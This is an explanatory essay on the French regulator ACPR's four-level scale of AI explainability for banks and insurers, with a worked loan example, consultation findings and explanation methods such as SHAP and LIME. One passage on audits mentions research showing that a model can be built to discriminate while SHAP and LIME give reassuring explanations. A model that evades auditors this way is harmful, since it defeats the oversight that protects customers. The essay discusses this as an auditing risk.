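# The ACPR's four levels of explanation for AI in banking and insurance

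## What are the four levels, and what does each one demand?

The Autorité de contrôle prudentiel et de résolution (ACPR) supervises banks and insurers in France. In *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, Dupont, Fliche and Yang (2020), of the ACPR's Fintech-Innovation Hub, proposed a four-level scale for the explanations that firms give of their AI systems: observation, justification, approximation and replication. They argue that how deep an explanation should go depends mainly on who receives it and on the risk of the process in which the firm uses the system. The ACPR published the scale in a discussion document in June 2020 and invited comments, but did not make it a rule.

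The work behind the four levels began in early 2018, when the ACPR set up a task force of banks, insurers, financial-technology companies and public authorities. A first paper came out that December, and the consultation on it drew 36 written replies (ACPR, 2019). Firms were eager for guidance from their regulator, so the ACPR asked for volunteers to show it real systems. The workshops ran from March 2019 to May 2020, according to the ACPR's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2020). Two dealt with money laundering and sanctions, where banks had trained models to raise or sort alerts about payments. Another two dealt with credit. A banking group presented its scoring models in one, and a consulting firm presented a platform for estimating the probability that a borrower defaults in the other. In the last, an insurer showed how it prefills quotes for home insurance. In the main workshops,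 data scientists from the ACPR and the firms went through source code and models together. The workshops were separate from the ACPR's supervision of the participants.

### The terms behind the scale

In machine learning, a training algorithm produces a model from past data, so a programmer does not write the decision rules by hand. The model then makes predictions about new cases. A linear regression algorithm, for example, produces a list of weights, and a decision-tree algorithm produces a tree of conditions with a predicted value at the end of each branch. Dupont and colleagues distinguish the training algorithm from the model but often call both an "algorithm", including in their definitions of the four levels.

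Strictly speaking, a black box is a model whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose inner workings are not. In *Tech Sprint sur l'explicabilité des algorithmes d'intelligence artificielle*, a report on a later ACPR competition, Dupont (2022) extends the term to models that can be inspected but are too complex for anyone to understand as a whole, such as deep neural networks. Both senses matter for level 4, where getting access to the code and understanding it are separate problems.

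Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one decision, such as the refusal of a particular loan, while a global explanation covers how the model behaves across all cases, including what generally separates accepted applications from refused ones.

Dupont and colleagues propose that firms evaluate an AI system on four principles: data management, performance, stability and explainability. Data management means handling data lawfully and fairly, and documenting how it is handled. Performance covers accuracy and business results, and stability covers whether the model keeps behaving properly as time passes and the data change. A firm can seldom maximise all four at once, and it may have to give up some accuracy to get a model that people can understand. Dupont and colleagues consider explainability the principle that most distinguishes AI from older business processes, and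 they divide it into two questions: how the algorithm works, and why it makes a given decision.

### One refused loan, explained four ways

The scale measures the depth of an explanation, which Dupont and colleagues treat as a continuum with four qualitatively distinct levels. To see how the levels differ, suppose a lender has trained a model to predict default from two facts about an applicant, and refuses any loan with a predicted risk above 25%.

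| Debt ratio | Missed payment | Predicted risk of default | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | No | 10% | Accept |
| High | No | 18% | Accept |
| Low | Yes | 22% | Accept |
| High | Yes | 40% | Refuse |

An applicant with high debt and a missed payment comes out at 40%, and the lender refuses the loan.

An explanation at **level 1, observation,** tells the recipient what the system is for and what it does. A firm can produce one empirically, by watching how the outputs vary with the inputs, or analytically, with an information sheet on the algorithm, the model and the data. Neither method involves analysing the code or the data. The refused applicant would learn that the lender uses a model to estimate the risk of default from debt ratio and missed payments, and refuses loans when that risk is above 25%. This example is small enough that someone could recover the whole table by sending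 in one application of each kind, without opening the model. But one of the credit models in Dupont's 2022 report had 322 input variables, too many for anyone to try every combination.

**Level 2, justification.** This level explains why the algorithm produces a result, in general or in one case. One way to do this is to simplify material from levels 3 and 4, possibly adding a counterfactual explanation, which states the smallest change to the inputs that would have changed the decision. The other is to train the model to produce a justification along with its prediction. For the refused loan, a level 2 explanation would give the combination of high debt and a missed payment as the reason. It could add that the risk would have been 18% without the missed payment or 22% with a low debt ratio, so either change alone would have secured the loan. The applicant can act on this, which is hardly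 true of level 1.

At **level 3, approximation**, the recipient learns how the algorithm works, often by inference from its behaviour. Besides the means available at the lower levels, the analyst can apply explanatory methods to the trained model (SHAP, which divides a prediction among the input variables, is a common one) or study the structure of the algorithm, the model and the data. In the example, the analyst would find that high debt alone adds 8 percentage points to the starting risk of 10%, and a missed payment alone adds 12. A rule that added both increases would give the refused applicant a risk of 30%. The model gives 40%, so it must add more risk for the combination than the sum of the two separate effects. As an approximation of the model, the additive rule gets all four decisions right but one of the four risk figures wrong.

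At **level 4, replication**, the question is how to prove that the algorithm works correctly, and Dupont and colleagues want a demonstrable answer. This means reviewing the source code line by line, analysing every dataset used, and examining the model and its parameters. A reviewer of the invented lender would rebuild the model from the code and the loan records, check that the copy returns 10%, 18%, 22% and 40%, and confirm that the program applies the 25% limit as the lender specified. A review this close could find faults that a few test applications would miss, such as code that counts a blank repayment history as a missed payment, but the resulting file would be of little use to the applicant.

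### Where the definitions are hard to pin down

In the English text, levels 1 and 3 both answer the question "How does the algorithm work?" In the French version (ACPR, 2020), level 1 answers "Que fait l'algorithme ?" (what does the algorithm do?) and only level 3 answers "how". The English text also links the possibility of an audit to the "why" question and the customer's understanding to the "how" question, while the French does the reverse. Dupont (2022) follows the French on both points, so the English wording is probably a translation error, and level 1 is better read as "what".

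A second difficulty, present in both languages, is what a level describes. Dupont and colleagues insist that it describes an explanation, not a model. For example, a firm can explain a decision tree at level 4 by setting out all its branches, or at level 1 by stating only that it is a decision tree working on certain variables. Level 1 is enough where nobody needs to see the detail or where the firm must not disclose it. Later, in their advice to auditors, they write that an algorithm has a "maximum explainability level". The two statements are compatible if the maximum means the deepest explanation that anyone could give of that algorithm. But the same passage also refers to the level that a firm's risk policy requires and assigns, which is a different thing. A simple tree in a harmless marketing tool could support a level 4 explanation and need only level 1. The difference matters to auditors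 because Dupont and colleagues advise them to concentrate code analysis on algorithms with an assigned level of 3 or 4 and, for those at 1 or 2, to check first that so low a level suits the risk.

The advice to auditors also makes the line between levels 2 and 3 less clear. Dupont and colleagues state there that explanations at levels 1 and 2 cannot rely on the model's architecture, but their definition of level 2 allows a simplified presentation of material from levels 3 and 4, which may well come from the architecture. They also place the explanatory methods that work on a trained model at different levels. In the definition, these methods are a way to reach level 3, while in the advice to auditors some of them are particularly suitable for algorithms that require only level 1 or 2. The two levels probably differ in how much of the analysis the recipient sees. For example, the same analysis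 can be used to tell a refused applicant about the missed payment and to show an analyst how much it affected the decision.

Level 4 calls for replication, which Dupont and colleagues explain in an appendix aims to reproduce a model's behaviour identically rather than to understand its inner workings in full detail, which may be impossible for deep neural networks. Astrid Bertrand, in Télécom Paris' *The ACPR’s guidelines on explainability* (2020), concluded that even black boxes could meet the criterion. She called this a major clarification, since many compliance professionals had doubted whether banks could use such models at all for critical functions. Her conclusion holds if a bank has the code, the training data and every weight of a neural network, because a second team can then rebuild it and compare the outputs, even though nobody can explain what each weight contributes. It does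 not hold if a supplier withholds these, because nobody can then review the model line by line.

Some firms had already voluntarily done much of what replication requires. During design and initial validation, they wrote their algorithms in several programming languages, sometimes three, a technique software engineers use for especially critical components. When independent versions agree, a programming error in one of them probably did not cause the result. Agreement is weaker evidence that the result is right. If applicants with high debt and a missed payment actually defaulted only 20% of the time, three faithful versions of the invented model would all still return 40%. Studying the datasets might expose that error, but replicating the model would not. Full review is also harder than the definition suggests. Dupont and colleagues point out that even an ordinary linear regression uses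 several outside software libraries, and that closed-source code is impossible to review.

In a footnote, the ACPR calls the idea of a level "an over-simplification of the quality of an explanation", meant to help firms choose a target and not to replace an analysis along several dimensions. An ideal explanation would be accurate, comprehensive, comprehensible, concise, actionable, robust and reusable, but no explanation can have all seven properties at once. In the loan example, the level 4 file is more accurate than the level 2 sentence but less concise, and a single number from 1 to 4 cannot show that trade-off.

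### What the 2020 consultation found

The ACPR took comments until 4 September 2020. Two of the 23 questions in its questionnaire dealt directly with the definitions. In one, the ACPR asked whether the four levels were clear, and in the other, whether they covered the whole range of uses in finance, from full transparency to black boxes, and whether four was the right number. Dupont (2020) analysed the results in December in *Gouvernance des algorithmes d’intelligence artificielle dans le secteur financier*. He had 26 written replies, averaging 18 pages, from banks, technology suppliers, consultancies, trade associations and research institutes, and added about ten telephone interviews.

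The consultation drew ten fewer replies than the first one. Dupont attributes the drop to the breadth of the questionnaire and regrets not making it clearer that partial answers were welcome. Some organisations did not reply because they had no objection, and some trade associations could not combine their members' views into one reply. The analysis is therefore not a representative survey of the industry. Dupont, who co-wrote the document under review, mostly reports what "some" or "many" respondents thought and gives few counts, so it is hard to judge how much support each objection had.

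Respondents broadly accepted the definitions and the number of levels, though some preferred three. They liked that the scale's steps are qualitative rather than quantitative. Many could not see how levels 2 and 3 fit together, especially how a level 2 explanation could rest on simplified results from level 3. Their confusion is understandable given how Dupont and colleagues describe the two levels. Respondents also considered these two levels the most important. The replies raised the possibility of dropping level 2 or splitting it into a simple and a detailed form.

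Respondents considered level 1 unimportant and useful mainly to people who are curious about a model but do not need to understand it. That judgement is a little harsh. A customer who was refused a loan and did not know that a model was involved would learn something from a level 1 explanation, though not the reason for the refusal.

Respondents criticized level 4 most sharply. They saw it as different from the other levels, difficult to reach in practice, and closer to a test of correct implementation or an audit trail than to an explanation. In a shorter summary of the replies, Dupont adds that some thought it unattainable and a matter of quality assurance. Some also feared that it would lead to excessive demands, such as access to a supplier's code, without helping the people affected by the decisions. The loan example largely supports these criticisms. A reviewer can certify that the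 program computes 40% correctly and still be unable to tell the applicant why. But a supervisor may need that certification, which a persuasive account of the reasons cannot provide.

A few respondents even doubted that the levels form a hierarchy, since they seem to complement one another. The definitions give both views some support. Levels 3 and 4 are defined as cumulative, each adding new methods to those of the levels below, but level 2 borrows from the levels above it. The order makes sense as a ranking of how closely someone has examined the system, but much less as a ranking of how well the recipient understands the decision.

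Almost all respondents wanted Dupont to illustrate the levels with worked cases. They suggested listing what each level would require of one type of model, or writing out the explanation of one decision, such as a refused loan, for each audience. Another idea was to list the algorithms that suit each level, for example by excluding deep learning from level 4. Bertrand's reading of level 4 allows deep learning, so informed readers disagreed about what the level permits. The ACPR did not reword the definitions in response, and when Dupont reprinted them in January 2022, he removed only the references to the appendices.

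## How does the required level depend on the audience and the risk?

Dupont and colleagues make the required level of explanation depend mainly on its recipient and on the risk. Dupont reports that respondents to the consultation broadly accepted both factors, and that only a few wanted to change the levels the ACPR had suggested for particular uses. Their objections mostly concerned the customer and the employee who works with the model's output.

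### The recipient and the risk

Dupont and colleagues describe three kinds of recipient, who differ in what they can follow and why they are asking. Customers need a simple explanation that they can understand without knowing the sales process or the algorithm behind it. For example, an insurer must tell a prospective customer why it is offering one product rather than another. Internal control teams, which monitor a process continuously, need a functional explanation of how well the process meets its business objectives, without covering the model's internal mechanics. Auditors need a technical explanation because they must check that the implementation matches its specification and that the model does not discriminate.

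The second factor is the risk of replacing all or part of a human-controlled process with AI. A bank must succeed in freezing the assets of people on sanctions lists, not merely try to, so using a model for some of that work increases the risk. A model that helps to compute a bank's solvency margin affects the assessment of the bank's soundness. By contrast, an insurer that sorts customers into segments in advance mainly needs accuracy, and Dupont and colleagues see no comparable need to explain the result.

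The risk depends partly on the recipient's job. In asset freezing, Dupont and colleagues rate it as particularly high for those who monitor or audit the model, since they must judge whether it performs as well as people did, and as more moderate for a daily user who keeps making the same checks as before. This overlap makes it hard to say how much audience and risk each contribute to the required level.

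### An earlier method that counts the cost

Three months before the ACPR published its document, *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) proposed a three-step method that also starts from context. A firm first describes the audience, the harm that the algorithm could cause, the applicable law and any operational need for explanations, such as safety certification. It then examines the technical tools available. Finally, it chooses global and local explanations, weighing their benefits against their costs.

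Beaudouin and colleagues count seven kinds of cost. A firm has to design the explanation function and may lose some accuracy by doing so. Logging every decision requires storage and can conflict with privacy law. Disclosure can reveal trade secrets or help criminals avoid detection. Giving an explanation also commits a firm to applying the same rule in future, and the extra work can slow innovation. On money laundering, Beaudouin and colleagues cite estimates that criminal transfers amount to 1–2% of world GDP and that the authorities seize less than 1% of them. If a demand for full explainability keeps banks from using the model that detects the most laundering, the loss to society could be considerable.

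Their rule is to choose the explanation with the greatest social benefit after subtracting the social cost. They suggest scoring costs as low, medium or high because many are hard to quantify, so applying the rule still depends on judgement.

Dupont and colleagues instead set the level first, based on the audience and the risk, and the level then limits which algorithms the firm can use. They want explanations to be proportionate to the risk but leave out cost-benefit analysis, which they think a firm should settle before adopting any tool. A firm that followed them could commit to a level 3 explanation before finding out what it would cost to produce.

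### Ten suggested levels

Dupont and colleagues illustrated the factors with AI systems that financial firms had already deployed. They based the levels on an initial market analysis and asked respondents to help validate or correct them.

| Use of AI | Recipient | Risks listed | Suggested level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance compensation offer | Customer | Operational (customer satisfaction) | 1 |
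| Insurance compensation offer | Internal control | Operational, compliance (honouring the contract), financial | 2 |
| Insurance compensation offer | Auditor | Operational, compliance (honouring the contract), financial | 3 |
| Prefilled insurance quote | Customer | Compliance (misinformation, failure to inform, discriminatory bias) | 2 |
| Prefilled insurance quote | Internal control or internal auditor | Compliance (misinformation, failure to inform, discriminatory bias) | 3 |
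| Solvency margin calculation | Validation team | Solvency model risk, compliance | 4 |
| Solvency margin calculation | The firm's governing bodies | Solvency model risk, compliance | 2 |
| Asset-freezing alert | Analyst | None, if the algorithm does not change the analyst's method | 1 |
| Asset-freezing alert | Internal control | Operational (false alarms and missed cases), compliance | 2 |
| Asset-freezing alert | Auditor | Operational (false alarms and missed cases), compliance | 3 |

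The audience accounts for most of the variation in the required level. For compensation offers, internal control and the auditor face the same listed risks, but internal control needs a level 2 explanation and the auditor needs level 3. The same is true of asset freezing. For solvency models, the required level differs by two between the team that validates the model and the board members who approve it. Auditors need level 3 whether the model proposes a payment to a policyholder or helps to enforce sanctions, so the difference in risk doesn't change their level.

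Risk matters more for customers, who move from level 1 for a compensation offer to level 2 for a quote. This is strange from the customer's point of view, because a quote commits them to nothing and is easy to correct, while a compensation offer determines how much they receive after a loss. The likely reason is that most of the listed risks are risks to the firm. For the customer who receives a compensation offer, Dupont and colleagues list only customer satisfaction. They list the risk that the insurer fails to honour the contract under internal control and audit, although the customer would lose the money. Beaudouin and colleagues ask what harm the algorithm could cause, so they would have more reason to place this customer higher.

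Some respondents proposed level 2 here because a customer unhappy with the amount would want to know why it was offered. They have the better argument, since a low offer is in effect a partial refusal, and without a reason the customer can hardly judge whether to contest it. In the ACPR's defence, the customer in this row has at least received an offer, because the typical system that Dupont and colleagues describe filters out damage reports that suggest fraud or excluded risks and sends them to human claims handlers.

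Level 4 appears only once, for the team that validates solvency models. Respondents wanted to limit even this use to validating scores used under the Basel III rules on bank capital. They did not want to require it for every score used to grant loans or help detect fraud. They recommended level 3 for the continuous monitoring of internal models.

Dupont and colleagues give no formula for combining the two factors. They ask everyone with a role in governing the algorithm to agree on the level, so a firm with a use outside the table has to reason by analogy. The most obvious omission from the table is granting credit, even though one workshop examined a banking group's models for lending to businesses and for financing used vehicles and household equipment. The group's validation team received the full source code and reran the training and testing, which comes close to level 4. Explanations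 were also meant for the model's designers and the teams monitoring it, and later for staff deciding whether to confirm or override a refusal. The workshop did not list the applicant as a recipient. By analogy with the quote, a refused applicant should get at least level 2, since a refusal has greater consequences than a quote and can be just as discriminatory. One respondent suggested level 2 or 3 as the default for any consumer.

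Another respondent wanted the level to depend also on the model's scope, measured for instance by the share of a bank's outstanding loans it covers. This makes sense for explanations to auditors and risk committees, because an error in a model that covers half the loan book can do far more damage to the bank than an error in a small pilot. It makes less sense for explanations to refused applicants, because the refusal affects them the same way however many other loans the model covers.

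Several respondents also pointed out that all the examples use tabular data and leave out customer chatbots and the automatic processing of documents, images and emails. For language models in particular, they thought that explanations were often of little use and that firms controlled the algorithm by checking its results.

### Why the sanctions analyst gets level 1

The asset-freezing workshop shows the reasoning behind the lowest level. The bank concerned used rule-based software to compare payment messages with sanctions and embargo lists, and two tiers of staff reviewed the resulting alerts. The first tier used a decision matrix and passed unresolved alerts to compliance specialists, who could release the payment, reject it or report a possible case of mistaken identity to the authorities. The bank then developed a neural network to send the most sensitive messages directly to the specialists.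 The network used features such as the phonetic distance between names, parts of addresses and the meaning of free text. It cut the first tier's workload by about 10% and slightly increased the second tier's.

A specialist who receives such an alert compares it with the sanctions list. Dupont and colleagues argue that this check is fairly simple and does not require knowing why the alert was raised. If the network misses a sensitive message, the alert goes through the ordinary, slower route. Level 1 is therefore enough for the specialist, provided that the network does not change how the specialist works. Internal control has a harder task, because a missed match has very serious consequences and internal control has to check whether the network is still working as it should. Understanding the patterns the network has learned from past filtering helps with this check.

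Some respondents wanted level 3 for the analyst because they thought explanations of individual alerts would help analysts trust the model and concentrate on the variables it had weighted most. One recommended level 4, citing the risks of non-compliance and discrimination. Level 4 is hard to justify for this recipient, since a line-by-line review of the code would not help anyone decide whether a payee is the person on the list. The case for level 3 is stronger. Dupont and colleagues themselves warn elsewhere that people tend to follow an algorithm even when it is wrong, partly because they fear being held responsible for contradicting it, and that an operator needs to understand a decision to override it. An analyst who knows that the network has classified a message as sensitive may be slower to clear it.

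A second workshop, with another bank, partly supports both positions. There the model looked for suspicious transactions and produced its own alerts, and specialists decided whether to pursue them. The specialists could not resolve these alerts by checking a list, and they did use explanations. They found simple tables of SHAP values inadequate, so the bank built them a clearer interface. Level 1 may well be enough for checking a name against a list, but that does not mean it is enough for other work on financial crime.

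The ACPR's more recent position also goes beyond what level 1 seems to offer. In *Implementing effective surveillance of AI in the financial sector*, Beau (2025), writing as the authority's designated chairman, argues that people who use a system daily must understand how it works and what its limits are, because otherwise they may distrust it systematically or trust it blindly. He does not assign numbered levels, and he describes the ACPR's earlier publications as "avenues for consideration" that have yet to be followed by a comprehensive policy.

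### Why the insurance customer gets level 2

In the home-insurance workshop, an insurer used a model to prefill quotes for people who already held another policy, such as car insurance. The model used neighbourhood statistics, building data, and postal and email addresses to predict whether the customer lived in a house or a flat, whether they owned it and how many rooms it had. For these three variables, 90% of the predictions were correct, allowing an error of one room. The model also predicted the year of construction and whether the customer would want cover for valuables.

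The insurer did not think customers needed an explanation of each prediction. Instead, it used a pop-up window to ask them to check the prefilled information and correct any mistakes. This was sensible, because customers know how many rooms they have. But any error they miss becomes a false declaration, which could lead to a dispute over a claim. How a form is prefilled can also influence what people buy. The insurer first ticked the option for valuables on every quote, and 60% of customers unticked it. It then used the model to decide when to tick the box.

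Dupont and colleagues suggest level 2 for the customer because it explains why the insurer recommended the policy. The pop-up covers the prefilled facts that the customer confirms on the form, but insurance law also requires the seller to explain why the product suits the customer's needs.

The evidence for level 3 in this case is thinner. Dupont and colleagues suggest it for internal control or internal auditors, and the insurer agreed that the teams monitoring the system needed explanations, especially of its errors. But the workshop did not cover whether anyone could provide explanations for internal control or external audit, so level 3 was a judgement about what those teams should have.

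### People affected by the decision

Astrid Bertrand, writing for Télécom Paris in August 2020, welcomed the ACPR's clarity about who needs which level of explanation. She noted that compliance staff who review a model's output would not have to be data scientists. In her summary, consumers get level 1, internal control gets level 2 or 3, and auditors typically get level 4. In the table, however, auditors get level 3 and customers get level 2 for a quote. Her main criticism was that the ACPR underestimated what affected individuals need. That criticism applies better to compensation offers than to quotes.

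She supported it with a Dutch case about SyRI, a government system that linked official records to detect benefit and tax fraud. The Hague District Court (2020) held that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to respect for private life. The government had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, and the law did not require it to tell people that the system had flagged them. The court found it difficult to see how anyone could defend themselves against being flagged in this way.

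Bertrand reads the judgment as giving individuals a right to understand a model even when humans validate its recommendations. The court did not go quite that far. It ruled on one piece of legislation governing a state system, and weighed the lack of transparency together with other failings, such as weak limits on the use of data. But its reasoning partly supports her reading, because it found that a SyRI report significantly affected a person's private life even though officials could not impose a penalty based solely on the report and did not always open an investigation. Having a human make the decision is therefore not enough to show that the person affected needs no explanation.

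For asset freezing, Dupont and colleagues saw no requirement to give reasons for algorithmic decisions that affect an individual. One respondent to the consultation complained that the ACPR had forgotten bank customers in this case. Maxwell and Vamparys argue in *Netherlands Welfare Case Sheds Light on Explainable AI for AML-CFT* that the Dutch court's reasoning could put the legality of opaque anti-money-laundering systems in doubt, since these too must be proportionate. The best reply for the ACPR is that a bank cannot reveal how it detects criminals without helping them to escape, which Beaudouin and colleagues list among the drawbacks of explanations. The Dutch government gave a similar reason for its secrecy, which left the court unable to verify what the government told it about the system. When a bank has good reason not to explain its decisions to customers, it is more important that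 an independent auditor can examine the model in depth.

Bertrand also found that the ACPR had not specified how firms should store and access the data needed for explanations. If someone contests a decision two years later, the firm may need a log of the inputs and the result, but keeping one is expensive and may conflict with the duty to delete personal data. Dupont and colleagues advise firms to archive each version of a model that they retrain, but a firm also needs the original input data to reproduce a decision from an old model.

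Her last objection was that the ACPR did not discuss what explanation the CNIL, France's data protection authority, would need if it wanted to check whether a bank's model discriminates. A respondent made the same point about the CNIL and Tracfin, the French financial intelligence unit. Both might count as auditors and receive level 3 explanations, but even financial supervisors have needs that a single level does not describe. *AI is Entering Regulated Territory* (2024) drew on workshops with 13 supervisors and six banking professionals, and identified seven needs that supervisors have when a bank must justify an anti-money-laundering model.

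## Which technical methods can supply each level, and how well do they work?

Dupont and colleagues group explanatory methods by the stage at which a firm applies them. Pre-modelling methods describe the data before training, explainable modelling produces a model that is easier to explain, and post-modelling methods explain a finished model without changing it. None of these is enough for level 4, because a reviewer has to examine the code, data and parameters directly.

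| Level | Main methods | Access the analyst needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1, observation | Information sheets on data and model; watching how outputs vary | Documentation, or the ability to send in test cases |
| 2, justification | Simplified findings from deeper analysis; counterfactuals; models that learn to give reasons | The model's outputs; for models that learn to give reasons, also the training code and a reason for every past case |
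| 3, approximation | SHAP, LIME and surrogate models; analysis of the model's structure | The ability to query the model; for structural analysis, also the code |
| 4, replication | Line-by-line review; rerunning the training | All code, datasets and parameters |

Some post-modelling methods also suit audits of systems that require only level 1 or 2, so methods and levels do not match exactly. An auditor can use these methods without seeing code or documentation, because they need only the model's inputs and outputs.

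### Documentation, built-in reasons and counterfactuals

For level 1, Dupont and colleagues point to standard information sheets on datasets and AI services, though they considered the existing formats too technical for customers and better suited to developers. Many respondents to the 2020 consultation had written their own formats. Dupont found that these covered much the same items, including the training data, modelling assumptions, decision threshold and measured performance.

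One way to reach level 2 is to train the model to give reasons. In a method called TED, the developer attaches a reason to each past case, and the model learns to predict both the outcome and the reason. A lender would need a reason for every loan in its records, and Dupont and colleagues think this is often unrealistic. They also warn that the reasons may not reflect how the model works. If loan officers had usually written "too much debt" on refused files, the model could learn to give that reason even for an applicant it had marked down for a missed payment.

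No respondent to the consultation used TED or any other explainable-modelling method, but the consulting firm in the ACPR's workshop on default risk had built a similar method. The firm started with a logistic regression, a standard credit-scoring formula that gives each input a weight, and trained a more complex model for comparison. It then looked for groups of borrowers whom the regression misjudged. In the case examined, 20% of borrowers accounted for 80% of the prediction error. An expert wrote simple rules for those groups, and the firm added the rules to the regression. The complex model never went into use, so nobody had to explain it. Adding the rules typically improved the regression's Gini score, which measures how well a model separates good borrowers from bad ones, by about 5%.

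Counterfactuals work with any model an analyst can query, because the analyst can find one just by changing the inputs until the decision changes. For the refused applicant in the invented example, either a low debt ratio or a clean payment record would have been enough. The debt ratio is more useful to mention, because an applicant can pay off debt but cannot undo a missed payment. Some methods therefore give more weight to changes the person can make.

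Many respondents knew little about counterfactuals. Some disliked them, fearing that applicants who learned what would have changed the decision would falsify their declarations. One thought customers would not readily accept an explanation based on one or two variables, such as how long they had been with the bank. Another saw an advantage in counterfactuals because they reveal little and so protect trade secrets. The worry about fraud is reasonable for income that applicants declare themselves, but much weaker for missed payments that the bank has on record.

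### Dividing the risk among its causes

To divide a prediction among the inputs, SHAP uses Shapley values, which in game theory divide a group's winnings among the players. Here the inputs are the players, and the winnings are the difference between the applicant's predicted risk and a reference risk. The share of input *i* is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

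*N* is the set of all *n* inputs, and *S* is any group of them that leaves out *i*. The term *v(S)* is the prediction when the inputs in *S* have the applicant's values and the others have the reference values. The square bracket is the change in the prediction when *i* joins the group. The fraction weights these changes so that the result is an average over every order in which the inputs could join.

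Two inputs can be added in only two orders. The reference applicant has low debt, no missed payment and a risk of 10%. If high debt is added first, it raises the risk from 10% to 18%, or 8 points. If it is added second, it raises the risk from 22% to 40%, or 18 points. Its average contribution is 13 points. The missed payment adds 12 points if it is added first and 22 if it is added second, so its average is 17. The two averages add up to the 30-point difference between 10% and 40%.

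With a low debt ratio, the model would have put the applicant's risk at 22%, below the 25% limit, and the lender would have granted the loan. An applicant who hears that high debt added 13 points might subtract them and conclude that the risk would still have been 27%. The subtraction gives the wrong answer because high debt and a missed payment together add 10 points more than the sum of their separate effects, and SHAP assigns half of this extra risk to each. A counterfactual avoids the mistake because the analyst runs the model on the changed application.

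The contributions also depend on the reference. If all four types of applicant were equally common, their average risk would be 22.5%. Relative to that average, high debt contributes 7.75 points and the missed payment 9.75. Both sets of figures are correct, but a firm that reports either without naming the reference gives an incomplete explanation.

The formula is also hard to compute because it runs over every combination of inputs. Seven inputs have 128 combinations, while 322 have about 10⁹⁷, so software has to take shortcuts.

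### Simpler explanations and what they lose

LIME explains one prediction by fitting a simple model to the black box's behaviour around that case. A global surrogate is a simple model that imitates the black box over all cases. For the invented lender, the straight-line formula that best fits the four risks gives 7.5%, 20.5%, 24.5% and 37.5%, while the lender's model gives 10%, 18%, 22% and 40%. This surrogate reaches the same decision as the model in all four cases, although each of its risks is off by 2.5 points.

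Dupont and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between "sobriety", meaning how easily a layperson can follow an explanation, and fidelity to the model. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) formalizes the trade-off. It treats an explanation as a function *g* that stands in for the model *f*, and measures the complexity of each by the length of the shortest program that computes it. If *g* is simpler than *f* by more than a fixed constant, the two must differ on at least one input. Otherwise, the shortest program for *g* would also compute *f*, so *f* could not be more complex than *g*.

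The theorem applies to any level 3 explanation that is much simpler than the model, but it does not establish in how many cases the two differ, or by how much. A few wrong risk figures may do no harm if the decisions stay the same. Rao also shows that a local explanation can be much simpler than a global one and still be accurate in the region it covers. This helps customers, who usually want to understand a single decision.

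Rao's second result covers smooth models, whose output changes by at most *L* times the change in the inputs. With *d* inputs and a permitted error of δ, the necessary complexity grows no faster than (*L*/δ)^*d* × log(*L*/δ). This is only an upper limit, so it does not support Rao's conclusion that the difficulty of explaining such models rises exponentially with the number of inputs. Many inputs can make a model hard to explain, but a linear model with 322 inputs is smooth, and 322 weights and a constant describe it completely. Rao also gives a lower limit, which, when rearranged, grows only in proportion to *d*.

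### What banks chose and what their staff could use

In the credit-scoring workshop, a banking group had built most of its models with gradient tree boosting, which combines decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The group tried both LIME and SHAP and chose SHAP because it gave local and global explanations, was easy to implement, and produced output that users found closest to what they knew from logistic regression. These reasons are sensible, but they don't show that SHAP described the models more faithfully than LIME did.

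The group was also considering counterfactuals, but expected the interface to need a lot of work. Some of its trees split applicants at points such as an age of 23.5 years, which would be awkward to give as a reason. The improvement over the traditional scoring model varied widely. The Gini score rose by only a few percentage points for household-equipment loans, but by up to 23 points for some models that had been weak.

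The bank in the suspicious-transaction workshop also used SHAP. Its data scientists worked directly with the SHAP values while building the model. Compliance staff found plain tables of these values inadequate. The interface that the bank designed after asking them what they needed still used SHAP, so the problem was how the values were presented, not how they were calculated. The share of alerts that led to a report to the authorities doubled after the bank introduced the model, but the workshop did not separate the effect of the explanations from that of the model's predictions.

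Consultation respondents most often named SHAP, LIME, global surrogates and partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes with one variable. Several doubted that LIME was reliable except on trivial models. Several also wanted the choice of level to take account of a method's stability, since some methods give radically different explanations for two almost identical cases. One trade association said relatively few explanatory methods were used in live systems, because its members mostly used them while building models. Another respondent warned that people find explanations most convincing in the form of a story, even if they are less complete or less faithful to the model.

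### Explaining a model from the outside

In June and July 2021, the ACPR held a competition, or Tech Sprint, to test how much these methods could explain when the model itself was hidden. As Dupont (2022) reports in *ACPR Tech Sprint on the explainability of artificial intelligence*, four lenders supplied nine models that predicted credit risk for individual customers. The teams could send in customer data and read the predicted risk, but they could not see the models, the training algorithms or the training data. Five models used seven or eight variables, three used 63 and one used 322. The models ranged from regressions to neural networks and combinations of several models.

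The teams ranked variables by importance and showed how they affected the predicted risk. They found it extremely difficult to work out which type of algorithm had produced a model, even though some searched the documentation for clues. This probably explains why so many used global surrogates, which work without that knowledge. Two of the models differed only in their training data, because one lender had deliberately over-represented defaults by customers with no earlier banking incident. This made past incidents matter less in that lender's model, which was visible from outside, but the teams did not work out the cause in the time they had.

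Dupont concludes that the difficulty of explaining a black box depended more on the number of variables than on the type of model. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, was sometimes as hard to explain as a more complex combination of models. With many variables, the analyst struggles to pick out the ones that matter, and the recipient struggles to follow the result. Some teams grouped related variables to address this. One method looked for the smallest set of variables that would almost always lead to the same decision, whatever the values of the rest.

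This evidence is only suggestive. Nine models are a small sample, and the only one with 322 variables was a random forest. A jury chose the winners after five-minute presentations, partly on how well the teams presented their work. The ACPR had also told the teams not to assess whether the predictions were sound.

An auditor who can only query a model may also be misled by explanations of its predictions. LIME and SHAP both work by altering inputs and observing how the predictions change. Dupont and colleagues cite research showing that a developer can exploit this to build a discriminatory model for which both methods give reassuring explanations. They suggest that auditors also run the model on their own test data, or build a "challenger" model and compare the two. Respondents doubted that either would work well in an external audit. A challenger built quickly and with less data would probably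 perform worse than the bank's model, and the auditor would learn little from comparing them. Dupont and colleagues note that a bank's credit model typically takes tens of employees several years to build.

### Reviewing the code

Full access removes much of this guesswork, but third-party software libraries still hinder level 4 and any level 3 analysis that examines the code. Dupont and colleagues mention certifying standard machine-learning components in advance, as authorities already do for some security software. They also advise reviewers to check how the developer set the hyperparameters, the settings that control training, because these strongly affect accuracy.

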